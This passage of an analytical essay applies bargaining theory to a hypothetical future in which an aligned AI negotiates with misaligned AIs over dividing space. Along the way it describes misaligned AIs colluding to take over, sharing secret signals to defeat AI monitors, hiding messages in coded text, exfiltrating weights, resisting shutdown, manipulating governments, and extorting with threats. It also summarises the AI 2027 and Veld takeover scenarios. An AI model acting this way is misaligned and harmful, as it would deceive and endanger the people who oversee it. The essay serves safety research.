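When M1 has 60 units, it can defeat the other two together, so nobody needs A and A has no leverage. A and M2 therefore have a strong reason to join forces before M1 has more than half of all power. But a party with only 2 units can decide the outcome if its rivals are evenly matched. Even humans without A might be in that position for a while, if they still controlled something that two equal AIs needed.

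Being pivotal doesn't guarantee A a third of the prize. If the three AIs agree on equal shares, M1 and M2 can drop A and take half each. A can then offer M2 60% to change sides and keep 40% for itself. That leaves M1 with nothing, so it has a reason to make A a better offer. No division ends this process. A division is stable only if every pair already receives everything it could take by force, which here is the whole prize. The three pairs' totals would then have to add up to three times the prize, but they can add up to only twice the prize because each AI belongs to two pairs.

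War could be destructive enough to stop the cycle, but it would have to destroy at least a third of the resources. If war destroys a fraction c of them, each pair can take only 1 − c, and a stable division requires 3(1 − c) ≤ 2, or c ≥ 1/3.

The instability also depends on the assumption that the stronger side always wins. If each side's chance of winning equals its fraction of total power, and war destroys a tenth of the prize, M1 and M2 together can expect 67.5% of the prize from attacking A. A peaceful split of 40%, 35% and 25% gives them 75%. They would gain by attacking only if their joint chance of winning exceeded about 83%.

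Distrust can protect A even when the stronger side always wins. If M1 and M2 destroyed A, M1 would have 40 units to M2's 35 and could destroy M2 next, so M2 should refuse the alliance. A should refuse to join either of the others for the same reason. If none of them can make a binding promise, all three may stay in power. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, found more generally that when a simple majority of power is enough to win, coalitions of two almost never hold together without outside enforcement, but coalitions of three or more can.

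They also found conditions under which the ruling coalition excludes the most powerful party. Suppose M1 has 45 units, M2 has 22, another misaligned AI, M3, has 18, and A has 15. M1 would outweigh any one or two parties that joined it, so they could not stop it from turning on them. M2, M3 and A have 55 units together, enough to defeat M1, and none of the three outweighs the other two. A, the weakest of the four, ends up in the winning coalition partly because it is too weak to threaten its partners.

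Binding agreements would remove this protection. If M1 and M2 in the original case merge, or build a joint successor before A can stop them, A has 25 units against their 75, and its disagreement point falls to zero. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the merged AI expects 90% from fighting, and splitting the remaining 10% equally leaves A with 5%.

That would still be about a billion galaxies by Ord's count, and far more than protection requires. But A's position would be much better if it had reached a binding deal with M2 first, since the two would then have 60 units against M1's 40. Better ways to make promises binding therefore help A only if M1 and M2 don't use them first.

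### Who could make the better offer

If A is absent or weak, humans might have to find partners among the misaligned AIs. In 2025, the researchers Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson discussed this possibility in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's repost of an essay criticising a scenario of AI takeover. Finnveden pointed out that AIs with entirely separate development histories might still all turn out misaligned, then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with a group of humans. If even one misaligned faction sided with people, it could inform on all the others.

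Davidson thought humans had advantages in such a deal. They can communicate their offers openly, and they have courts and contracts they are committed to upholding. AIs plotting a takeover are planning to break the law and lie, which gives them less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have undermined the rule of law. Humans might also have to give up very little, because an AI with satiable preferences wouldn't need a large share of future resources.

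Finnveden favoured making offers but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought that AIs that were far smarter than people, used everywhere and eager for resources would probably find some way to communicate. People would then have to promise them a large percentage of all future resources, and he thought it less than 50% likely that people would do so, even to save themselves. Giving up that much would also, in his view, be a serious loss for anyone who cares about the long-run future.

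He also doubted that people could tell which faction was misaligned. One AI might accuse another of plotting, the other might deny it, and both might offer arguments too complicated for anyone to check. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides and humans judge. Finnveden expected debate to fail once AIs became capable enough, mainly because they would know things that people couldn't find out. Davidson replied that some evidence could be simple, such as a record of an AI trying to copy its own weights out of a company. But he accepted that a careful AI might choose only plots too complicated for another AI to explain to people.

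Finnveden and Davidson also disagreed about how much AIs would depend on promises. Finnveden expected the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some power after the takeover. Davidson answered that people could do this too, and could also use legal institutions. He thought a few individuals might be able to make a credible offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden thought that, without a government's support, a few individuals would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights, or weapons it could use if people broke their word. He allowed that an AI with modest wants might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet.

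Davidson eventually conceded that AIs might fail to make useful deals at first but would learn to as they became more capable, whereas humans might never learn. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an online essay, similarly argues that it is odd to expect AIs to cooperate with people but not with each other. Davidson's case is strongest while AIs are capable enough to be useful allies but still need human institutions to enforce their agreements.

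Having A present would answer several of Finnveden's doubts. A could follow the competing accusations, assess M2's offers, and hold weapons that M2 might accept as security. But people would still have to know that A was the aligned one, and M1 would have a strong incentive to persuade them that it wasn't.

### Paying a misaligned AI to change sides

Redwood Research frames its proposal for deals with early misaligned AIs in terms of coalitions. An early AI has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future for itself. It can help humans against a more capable future AI, or help that AI instead. It could help humans by pointing out security flaws or revealing the secret signals that AIs use to cooperate when one monitors another.

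Humans have an advantage over a later misaligned AI in bargaining with an early one, because humans already exist and can negotiate. The later AI can't promise anything yet, so the early one would have to help it and hope for a reward. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city and hoping the conquering army will be grateful, which has worked out well for some traitors and badly for others. Humans might need to reward only one AI or a few, whereas a city may have too many potential traitors to reward them all.

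The early AI still has to believe that humans will pay. Redwood Research suggests holding back most of the donation to the AI's foundation until humans have much better tools for judging whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have a stake in a future that humans control. It would also have to trust the foundation's trustees, who would need to be legally bound and sincere, since existing law does not recognize an AI as a person who can sue.

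This advantage disappears once the rival AIs exist together. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an online proposal, predicts that an AI of roughly human ability would find humans easier to deal with than an unknown successor. It treats this as much less likely for AIs well above human level, because two of them could talk in secret, understand how each other makes decisions, and perhaps change their own code to make a promise binding. They would also be obvious allies, since neither would yet be in control.

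The proposal also gives a formula for when a payment would work. Suppose that M2 can help either humans or M1 and doesn't otherwise care who wins. Humans win with probability h if M2 helps M1, and with probability h + d if M2 helps them instead. If they win with M2's help, they give it a payment worth H to it, and M1 offers a payment worth B on the same terms. M2 helps humans if

(h + d)H > (1 − h)B.

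If h is 50% and d is 10%, humans can outbid M1 with a payment worth only 83% as much as M1's. If h is 5% and d stays at 10%, their payment must be worth more than six times as much as M1's. If M1 then offered a resource-hungry M2 5% of everything, humans would have to offer about 32%.

Humans could still gain from giving M2 that much. They would have a 15% chance of winning and would keep 68% of everything if they won, or about 10% on average, compared with 5% if M2 helped M1. But if M2 is satiable and either side could satisfy it completely, offering it a larger share makes no difference, and M2 joins whoever is more likely to win and keep their promise. It would expect to be satisfied 15% of the time with humans and 95% of the time with M1. Davidson is right that a small share is enough to satisfy such an AI, but M1 can offer it that share too.

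Trust can reverse this result only if M2 thinks M1 is extremely unreliable. If M2 thinks humans would keep their promise 90% of the time, it still prefers M1 unless it thinks the chance that M1 would keep its promise is below about 14%. A good reputation matters much more when the two sides are more evenly matched. When h is 50%, a satiable M2 that trusted humans 90% of the time would choose them even if it were certain M1 would keep its promise, because 0.6 × 0.9 is 54%.

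The formula changes slightly if M2 would welcome M1's victory for its own sake, perhaps because similar training gave them similar goals. Humans would then have to offer M2 a larger share of resources. The proposal therefore recommends that developers deliberately vary how they train successive AIs, without giving up on aligning any of them, so that a misaligned AI is less likely to share goals with the next one.

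A resource-hungry M2 could also start a bidding war. If it can shift the outcome by ten percentage points, neither side should give it more than a tenth of the future on average. Humans with a 15% chance of winning with M2's help could promise it up to two thirds of what they win, while M1, with a 95% chance with M2's help, could promise about 10.5%. These maximum offers are worth the same to M2 on average, so even the weaker side can match its rival's bid if M2 trusts both equally. But M1 and the humans could avoid giving M2 anything by making a deal with each other. The proposal doesn't say where such bidding would end, and in the three-party example with 40, 35 and 25 units of power, no division is stable.

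## Threats against what humans value

M can get better terms without becoming stronger by threatening the people A acts for. For example, it might tell A that it will release a plague on Earth unless A hands over more galaxies. M has no use for the plague itself and would not release it if A had nothing to give. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as one party announcing that it will do something harmful, which it would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the other gives something up.

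M can tell A what M would gain by fighting without making a threat. If M would win 30% of fights, refusing any share below 30% is not a threat, because M would fight for the territory whether or not A could bargain.

### Telling a threat from a trade

A useful test for distinguishing threats from trades is to ask what the misaligned AI would do if the human-aligned AI could neither hear its demands nor hand over resources. The misaligned AI's offer to stop is a trade if it would go ahead with its plan anyway, and a threat if it would drop the plan.

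Suppose M wants to build around the Sun. The design that uses the fewest resources would freeze the Earth, and a design that spared the Earth would use one more unit. M would freeze the Earth even if A didn't exist, so when A gives M resources in exchange for using the other design, it is trading. M may demand far more than one unit, and the people on Earth may feel that M is extorting them, but they are still better off than if M had been unable to talk to A.

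The answer changes if M chose the destructive design because it expected A to make concessions. M could also have made that choice years earlier, by putting its factories where they can expand only by consuming the Earth. By the time talks begin, destroying the Earth really would be M's most efficient option. A would have to apply the test to M's earlier decisions as well, and M could easily hide its reasons for them.

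War can involve both incidental harm and threats. If M bombs power stations to weaken A, people die as a by-product of something M wants anyway. If M targets cities with no military value, it is using the deaths as leverage. A's own promise to retaliate is a threat by the same definition, since retaliation may gain A nothing once an attack has happened. M can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but an AI that ignored every threat would ignore this one too, and such threats may help keep the peace.

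In his 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. He suggests that training AIs to detect threats reliably may be critical to avoiding the worst outcomes.

### Why A is more exposed

An aligned AI's concern for people gives a misaligned AI a great deal to threaten. Baumann expects that an AI trying to extort a system that had learned human preferences might look for the most effective way to violate those preferences, such as killing people.

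Many people think a world full of suffering is worse than an empty one, so for the human-aligned AI (A), some outcomes are far worse than getting no resources. The misaligned AI (M) might be able to produce such outcomes using few resources, by creating minds that suffer. M may have no comparable weakness, because if it cares only about its calculations, the worst that can happen to it is getting no resources and running none.

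The aligned AI could threaten to ruin galaxies that a misaligned AI wants, but that would also ruin them for humans. If the misaligned AI hated something, the aligned AI might be unwilling to create it, or the people the aligned AI serves might forbid it. The size of the aligned AI's disadvantage in making threats depends on what the misaligned AI cares about, which nobody knows. Misaligned AIs might also have goals that leave them open to threats, from each other as well as from the aligned AI.

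### How a threat changes the split

In Nash's original solution, the disagreement points are fixed. In his second model, published in 1953, each side first chooses what it will do if talks fail. These choices set the disagreement points, and the sides then divide the prize as in the original solution.

With linear utilities, changing either side's disagreement payoff by one point shifts the shares by half a point, so M gains from any threat that would hurt A more than carrying it out would hurt M. If carrying out the threat would lower A's payoff by d and M's by c, M's share rises by (d − c)/2.

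In the earlier example, A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and M with probability 0.3, and A gets 65% of the resources. Now M prepares a plague that it will release if the talks fail. A considers the plague as bad as losing 20% of all resources, and M would lose 1% by releasing it. A can make its own threat in response, which would take 5% from M and 2% from A if carried out.

| Threats | A without a deal | M without a deal | A's share in a deal | Loss if talks fail |
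|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 65% | 10% |
| M only | 40% | 29% | 55.5% | 31% |
| Both | 38% | 24% | 57% | 38% |

M gains 9.5 percentage points by threatening to release a plague, even though it never releases it. A's counter-threat recovers only 1.5 of those points and would make failed talks even more destructive. If M instead threatened to create suffering that A considered as bad as losing 140% of all resources, A's disagreement point would be −80%. The Nash solution would then give M everything, although A would still be twice as likely to win the war.

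These results depend on M carrying out its threat. Once the talks have failed, M would be giving up 1% to release a plague that no longer gains it anything, so A might reasonably expect M not to release it. Nash assumed that both sides had to carry out their threats. AIs that can read each other's code or build a joint successor might bind themselves in this way, so the methods that make promises credible could make threats credible too.

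### Refusing to give in

A could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If M knows this in advance and cares only about results, it has no reason to threaten.

A has more trouble deterring threats that take few resources to carry out, though, because M will be willing to make them unless it is very sure that A will stick to its policy of refusing. Suppose M demands another 10% of all resources and would use up 1% carrying out the threat if A refused. M gains on average if it thinks A is more than 9% likely to give in. If carrying out the threat used up 10%, that chance would have to be above 50%.

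The policy also has to work nearly every time when the threatened harm is extreme. If A always gives in, it loses 10%, and more if M makes another demand. If A refuses and M releases the plague, A loses the equivalent of 20%. Refusing is better on average as long as the policy stops at least half of such threats. If M instead threatens the suffering that A regards as equal to losing 140%, the policy would have to stop about 93% of threats.

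M might threaten A despite the policy because it doubts that A means it, or because it committed to the threat before it knew about the policy. Baumann adds that threateners may want to punish anyone who adopts such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. They would direct the punishment at whatever A cared about when it chose the policy, which here means people.

A could also give in only some of the time. Suppose A and M must divide ten galaxies and will lose all ten if they can't agree. A thinks five each is fair, but M insists on eight. If A accepts with a probability slightly below 5/8, M expects slightly less than five galaxies, so it would do better to ask for five. A still gets two galaxies whenever it accepts. But the policy requires an idea of what is fair, and M may have a different one.

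### The race to commit first

If the aligned AI can discourage threats by committing to refuse them, the misaligned AI can gain by committing to a threat first. Researchers call this a commitment race. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

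The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes how two AIs could commit to incompatible demands. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and verification is slow enough that both demands are fixed by the time either AI learns what the other has done.

Suppose that an aligned AI, A, and a misaligned AI, M, are equally strong and a war would destroy 30% of the resources at stake, so each expects 35% from fighting. If only M locks in a demand for 60%, A does better to accept 40%. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resources evenly. By locking in, M therefore gains 10 percentage points if A hasn't done so, but loses 5 if A has, because they then go to war. M should lock in its demand unless it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that A has already done so. A can reason the same way, so both may lock in and end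 up in a war that neither wanted.

A could instead commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that M has already made an incompatible commitment. But if M expects A to back down, M has even more reason to make such a commitment first.

The outcome of such a race depends on which AI learns of the other's commitment, not on which committed first. If A studies M carefully before deciding, it may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Both AIs therefore have a reason to commit while they still know little about each other, when they are most likely to make mistakes.

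Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can be dangerous. In the earlier case of starlight and cold gas, the Nash solution gives M 90% of its possible value and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 83%. If A has committed to punish M if M demands more than 83%, and M has committed to punish A for offering less than 90%, they will fight, although each thinks it is only defending a fair division.

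Some researchers doubt that capable AIs would get into these races. They argue that a sensible AI would give no advantage to a rival that committed itself only to exploit others, so there would be no reason to do it. But this deters only rivals that expect it before they commit, and M might have committed itself early, when it expected A to yield. The policy for dividing ten galaxies works in that simple game, but nobody has shown how to extend it to every kind of negotiation.

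People seldom carry out devastating threats, which is some evidence that AIs might not either. But people can't rewrite their own minds to make a threat irrevocable, and most live among many others who would remember and retaliate. One proposed remedy for commitment races is a waiting period during which anyone can withdraw a commitment after seeing everyone else's. All the AIs would have to agree to this period before committing to anything else, and they might then compete to make the last decision before it ended.

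### Giving M something harmless to threaten

Another approach is to make threats harmless when A does face them. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that A adopts so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named the idea and published the first account of it.

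In Baumann's example, an agent that fears death threats starts to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Anyone who wants to extort money from it can then threaten to make the sphere. The agent may still pay, but if it refuses, the extortionist only makes a sphere.

A could also use a surrogate goal against the plague threat. It would come to regard M spending 1% of all resources on platinum as just as bad as the plague, which would use the same amount of M's resources. M could then make the same demand with the same chance of success. If they reached a deal, A would still get 55.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points less than it would get without the threat. If the talks failed, M would make platinum and nobody would die of plague.

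M has to believe that A's new goal is real. After adopting it, A has a reason to keep it secret, because nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change beforehand or building the goal into an AI from the start. M might also verify the goal by running a faithful simulation of A.

If A cares equally about the platinum and the plague, M has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making A care slightly more about the platinum, its surrogate goal, so that M could get the same concession with a threat that takes slightly fewer resources. A could also become less willing to give in to threats against people, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could do harm if M overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened people anyway.

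M might still threaten both people and the surrogate at once to put more pressure on A. Baumann proposes letting the surrogate grow without limit, so that M can raise the stakes by threatening bigger spheres. He also wants surrogate threats to be about as attractive to M as the original ones. If they are much less attractive, M may go back to threatening people or punish A for the change. If they are more attractive, A will face more of them. This balance could shift if platinum became cheaper to mine. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists among the main obstacles that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

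Several aligned AIs would also need to coordinate on the same surrogate goal. If each chose a different one, the misaligned AI could pressure only one of them at a time with threats involving platinum or some other harmless thing, but it could still pressure all of them at once by threatening humanity.

A might later want to drop its surrogate goal, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought this problem made the idea unworkable. Baumann thinks A could solve it by also caring about keeping its new goals.

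Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both versions equally often.

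Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. A method with three separate steps worked much better. The model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original, so it couldn't reason that burning money would hurt nobody. Additional training worked about as well as the three-step method but had more side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios about burning money, training changed the model's decisions by about 9%, compared with roughly 1% to 5% for the three-step method.

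These tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. Some models never gave in, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to write special instructions to get sensible behaviour. The experiments don't show whether real threateners would switch to the surrogate, because no rival was choosing what to threaten.

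### Bargaining as before, with a less harmful failure

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in the instructions parties give their negotiators that is certain to leave no party worse off than under the original instructions.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each has an expert negotiator decide whether to demand the desert or let the other country have it. By default, both countries raise armies, and they go to war if both demand the desert. Under the new instructions, neither country sends an army, but each tells its negotiator to treat conflicting demands as if they meant war.

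| What the negotiators do | Value to the countries by default | Value under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each |

The negotiators face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make the same demands as before. Only the result of a clash changes. If each negotiator would demand the desert a quarter of the time, they would clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, only to assume that negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

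Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones. If one country disarmed alone, the other could invade, gaining 5 and leaving its victim with −5.

A and M could keep their original demands but agree that if those demands clash, they will accept the result of a simulated war or of a lottery with the same odds. They could also agree to a less destructive fight. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while its rival demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They agree beforehand that if neither gives way, both will try to take over without using the device.

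This has an advantage over the Nash solution, because A and M only have to agree on what happens if they don't reach a deal, not on what is fair.

### When both sides would accept

A may worry that M will bargain harder once failure is less dangerous. If M would demand 50% when the alternative is a real war but 60% when it is a simulated war, A could lose by agreeing to the simulation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to rule this out. A could require M to make the same demand whether or not A joins the arrangement. But M might demand 60% either way because it expected A to join when it chose its demand. A stricter rule would hold M to what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that A would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter rule is necessary, and both rules would be hard to enforce without knowing what M would have done in other circumstances.

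A and M also have to choose the same arrangement. A might prefer a lottery with 65–35 odds while M insists on 60–40, which brings back the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial solution for parties that submit programs able to read each other. Each program checks whether the original demands would clash and, if so, looks for a substitute that both programs accept.

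They illustrate the problem with two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its favourite slot, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person would get at least 1 from either of the first two slots, so neither assistant loses anything by agreeing to fall back on the third slot if they clash.

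DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party will want a program that guarantees it at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it (an outcome is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse). They also prove that the method can't guarantee more than this.

The guarantee may not be worth much to A. One efficient way to divide the galaxies gives all of them to M, so the guarantee might leave humans with nothing. It would still rule out the suffering that gave A a disagreement point of −80%, and preventing that suffering may matter most. If M had no use for the solar system, every efficient outcome would leave it to humans, so the guarantee would include protection for them.

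The proofs assume that neither party expects the other to punish it for being willing to use a substitute. They also assume that the parties commit simultaneously and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. In a commitment race, however, one party may commit first. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies arrangements that rely on commitments others can check afterwards. Such commitments should be easier to make, but checking them after a war helps only if someone can still punish the party that broke its word.

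The reasoning for such arrangements also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself has pointed out. An arrangement can be better for A than its default plan without being the best plan A could choose. A might do better still by refusing all threats, so a further argument is needed to show that the default is the right comparison.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that people or early AIs will accidentally make this impossible. Surrogate goals may work only if A adopts them before it makes other commitments. If A decides its demands after adopting a surrogate goal, it still regards a failed threat as harmful and has reason to be careful. If A decides its demands first, knowing that any threats will later target the surrogate goal instead, it can demand too much, and M may then refuse to take part.

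A sensible rule forbidding A to change its values without human approval could also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, A couldn't make it even to prevent worse harm later. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when an AI has no way to consult people, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. But developers would have to write that exception before they could be sure the AI was aligned, and a misaligned AI might try to use it to justify other changes.

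## Two published scenarios in which AIs divide space

Models of bargaining leave open who would make the first offer, what each side would ask for and how governments would respond. Two works of fiction fill in these details. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and AIs make a deal with each other in both. Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, from early 2026, starts in a similar world but has more companies close to the lead and a misaligned AI that resists shutdown.

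### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find evidence that their best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is close behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues anyway, and Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. Only China's AI, DeepCent-2, realises this, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

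Each AI then convinces its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and gains control of a new arsenal in response. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. On the AIs' advice, they replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. It actually pursues a mixture of the goals of the two AIs that designed it. It waits until it is very sure of winning, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

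International monitors watched America replace its chips, and China went through a similar procedure. The monitors could confirm which AI was running, but not its goals.

Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that Earth could have survived if Agent-4 had cared about it, since Mercury and the asteroids also had material to mine. But neither AI that designed Consensus-1 had any reason to ask for Earth's protection.

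### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut down Agent-4, go back to an older model and train new AIs whose reasoning they can read in English. This uses up OpenBrain's lead, but the American government gets OpenBrain most of its rivals' computers, leaving it with about five times DeepCent's computing power. By April 2028 the company has an aligned AI, Safer-4, that is far more capable than any person.

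In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government. It admits that it is misaligned, perhaps through coded phrases in its public writing whose meaning it could later deny. It wants computing power and interesting research tasks forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. Safer-4 answers that it is aligned and will one day help Americans and their allies settle the universe.

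Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, because it and the United States are stronger, and that DeepCent-2 will get the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no percentages, and say only that the method of division resembles a game-theoretic calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its computing power, and that a war would destroy a tenth of the resources. Safer-4 could then expect 75% from fighting and DeepCent-2 15%. Splitting the 10% saved by avoiding war equally would give them 80% and 20%.

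The AIs also agree that DeepCent-2 will help Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one friendly to America, in return for a few extra percent of all resources. By Ord's count, each percentage point is about 200 million galaxies. DeepCent-2 doesn't care who governs China, so the size of its extra share reflects how much the American side wants the change. In 2030, China's AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows.

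A public treaty hides the AIs' real agreement. Both countries adopt Consensus-1, an AI whose overriding aim is to enforce that agreement regardless of later orders or retraining. They also adopt new chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, starting with the most important, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

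Consensus-1 has the same name and much the same public purpose in both endings, but in one it helps people settle the stars and in the other it kills them. Although the endings differ in many ways, the difference that matters in the negotiation is that one of the two AIs designing their successor is aligned in the ending where people survive.

### How Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space

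In Veld's scenario the aligned AI is Elara-3, built by Elaris Labs. Agent-4 is again OpenBrain's misaligned AI. When it expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment, it helps Chinese hackers steal its weights and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. The United States shuts Agent-4 down, but copies survive elsewhere. Agent-4 then offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, begin to use it.

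By the end of 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many of these countries' drones and missiles, and Agent-4 is helping terrorist groups make dangerous viruses. Neither AI has broken into any country's nuclear command system. The two AIs estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would make things worse for them, because America has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be much more capable than they are. They are like Fearon's declining state, which has to fight or settle before its rival grows stronger.

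In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the warnings, but Elara-3 advises against it because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry and then stops. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a war large enough to cripple humanity's defences, so they secretly contact Elara-3.

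The two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, tell Elara-3 about their weapons and offer to leave it the Earth if it will divide the rest of the universe with them. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to manage for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts. Elara-3 and the United States get only a quarter even though they are stronger than the two misaligned AIs combined.

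### Enforcing the deal

The AIs need an enforcement mechanism because Elara-3 would otherwise soon be strong enough to take everything back. They persuade governments to sign an arms control treaty that halts AI development. The first stage, which begins at the start of 2028, shuts down roughly 90% of AI computing power. This restrains the American side most, since it has the most computers and the most to gain from further research. The United States also has to watch for new biological weapons, which are Agent-4's main way to cheat.

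Shutting down so many computers is just about bearable because companies had used only 13% of them to serve customers. Even so, companies have to ration access to their AIs, the economy is in disarray, and some people want to leave the treaty. All three AIs advise governments to stay. By spring, better inspection devices let companies restore the fast connections between their chips, and factories deliver the first chips that run only Consensus-1.

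By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. Its task of dividing space begins decades later, when humans and AIs leave Earth. In Veld's story, it successfully makes each party keep to its share.

Until Consensus-1 is in place, Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their takeover plans ready in case the treaty collapses.

### Should Elara-3 have accepted 25%?

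Suppose that a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success and that humans get everything if it fails. If Elara-3 values each galaxy as much as the last, fighting is worth 90% of all resources to it, more than the 25% it accepts. If the war also destroys a fraction d of what humans would win, fighting is worth 0.9(1 − d), so accepting 25% is better only if d is more than about 72%.

Risk aversion could also justify the deal. Suppose war destroys nothing and Elara-3's utility is its share raised to some power r. A sure quarter is then at least as good as a 90% chance of everything if 0.25ʳ ≥ 0.9, meaning r is 0.076 or less. An AI with r = 0.076 would consider 1% of the universe 70% as good as all of it.

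| Elara-3's utility | Lowest acceptable share if war destroys nothing | Lowest acceptable share if war destroys half | Loss from war that would justify accepting 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share | 90% | 45% | 72% |
| Square root of its share | 81% | 40.5% | 69% |
| Its share to the power 0.076 | 25% | 12.5% | None |

Ordinary risk aversion, represented here by the square root, hardly helps, because Elara-3's gamble is already 90% safe.

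Veld gives two reasons for the split. Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war, and it is as risk-averse as the people it represents. The table shows that avoiding war has to be the main reason unless Elara-3 is extremely risk-averse. The harm of a war on Earth would also have to come mainly from the deaths, since leaving for space later would put almost nothing out of reach. For fighting to be worth 25% instead of 90%, Elara-3 would have to regard the expected harm as equal to losing 65% of everything, or 13 billion galaxies. If the war would kill a billion people, Elara-3 would be valuing each life at 13 galaxies.

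Someone who measures the future by the number of good lives in it would find that exchange absurd, but many other people would probably accept it because they care about the people alive now and have no use for distant galaxies. Suppose the people whom Elara-3 serves get 90% of the value they want from surviving and keeping the solar system, and the other 10% is proportional to their share of space. A deal that gives them 25% of space then provides 92.5% of that value, whereas fighting provides at most 90%, so the deal is reasonable for people whose preferences are mostly satiable.

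These preferences don't explain why the negotiation ended at 25%. The same people would prefer protection and 1% of space to a fight, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 could have demanded much more. Elara-3 could also have offered much less. Veld describes the misaligned AIs as closer to neutral about risk than most humans, and they had only a 10% chance of winning a fight. If they valued every galaxy equally, they would have done better to accept 15% between them than to fight.

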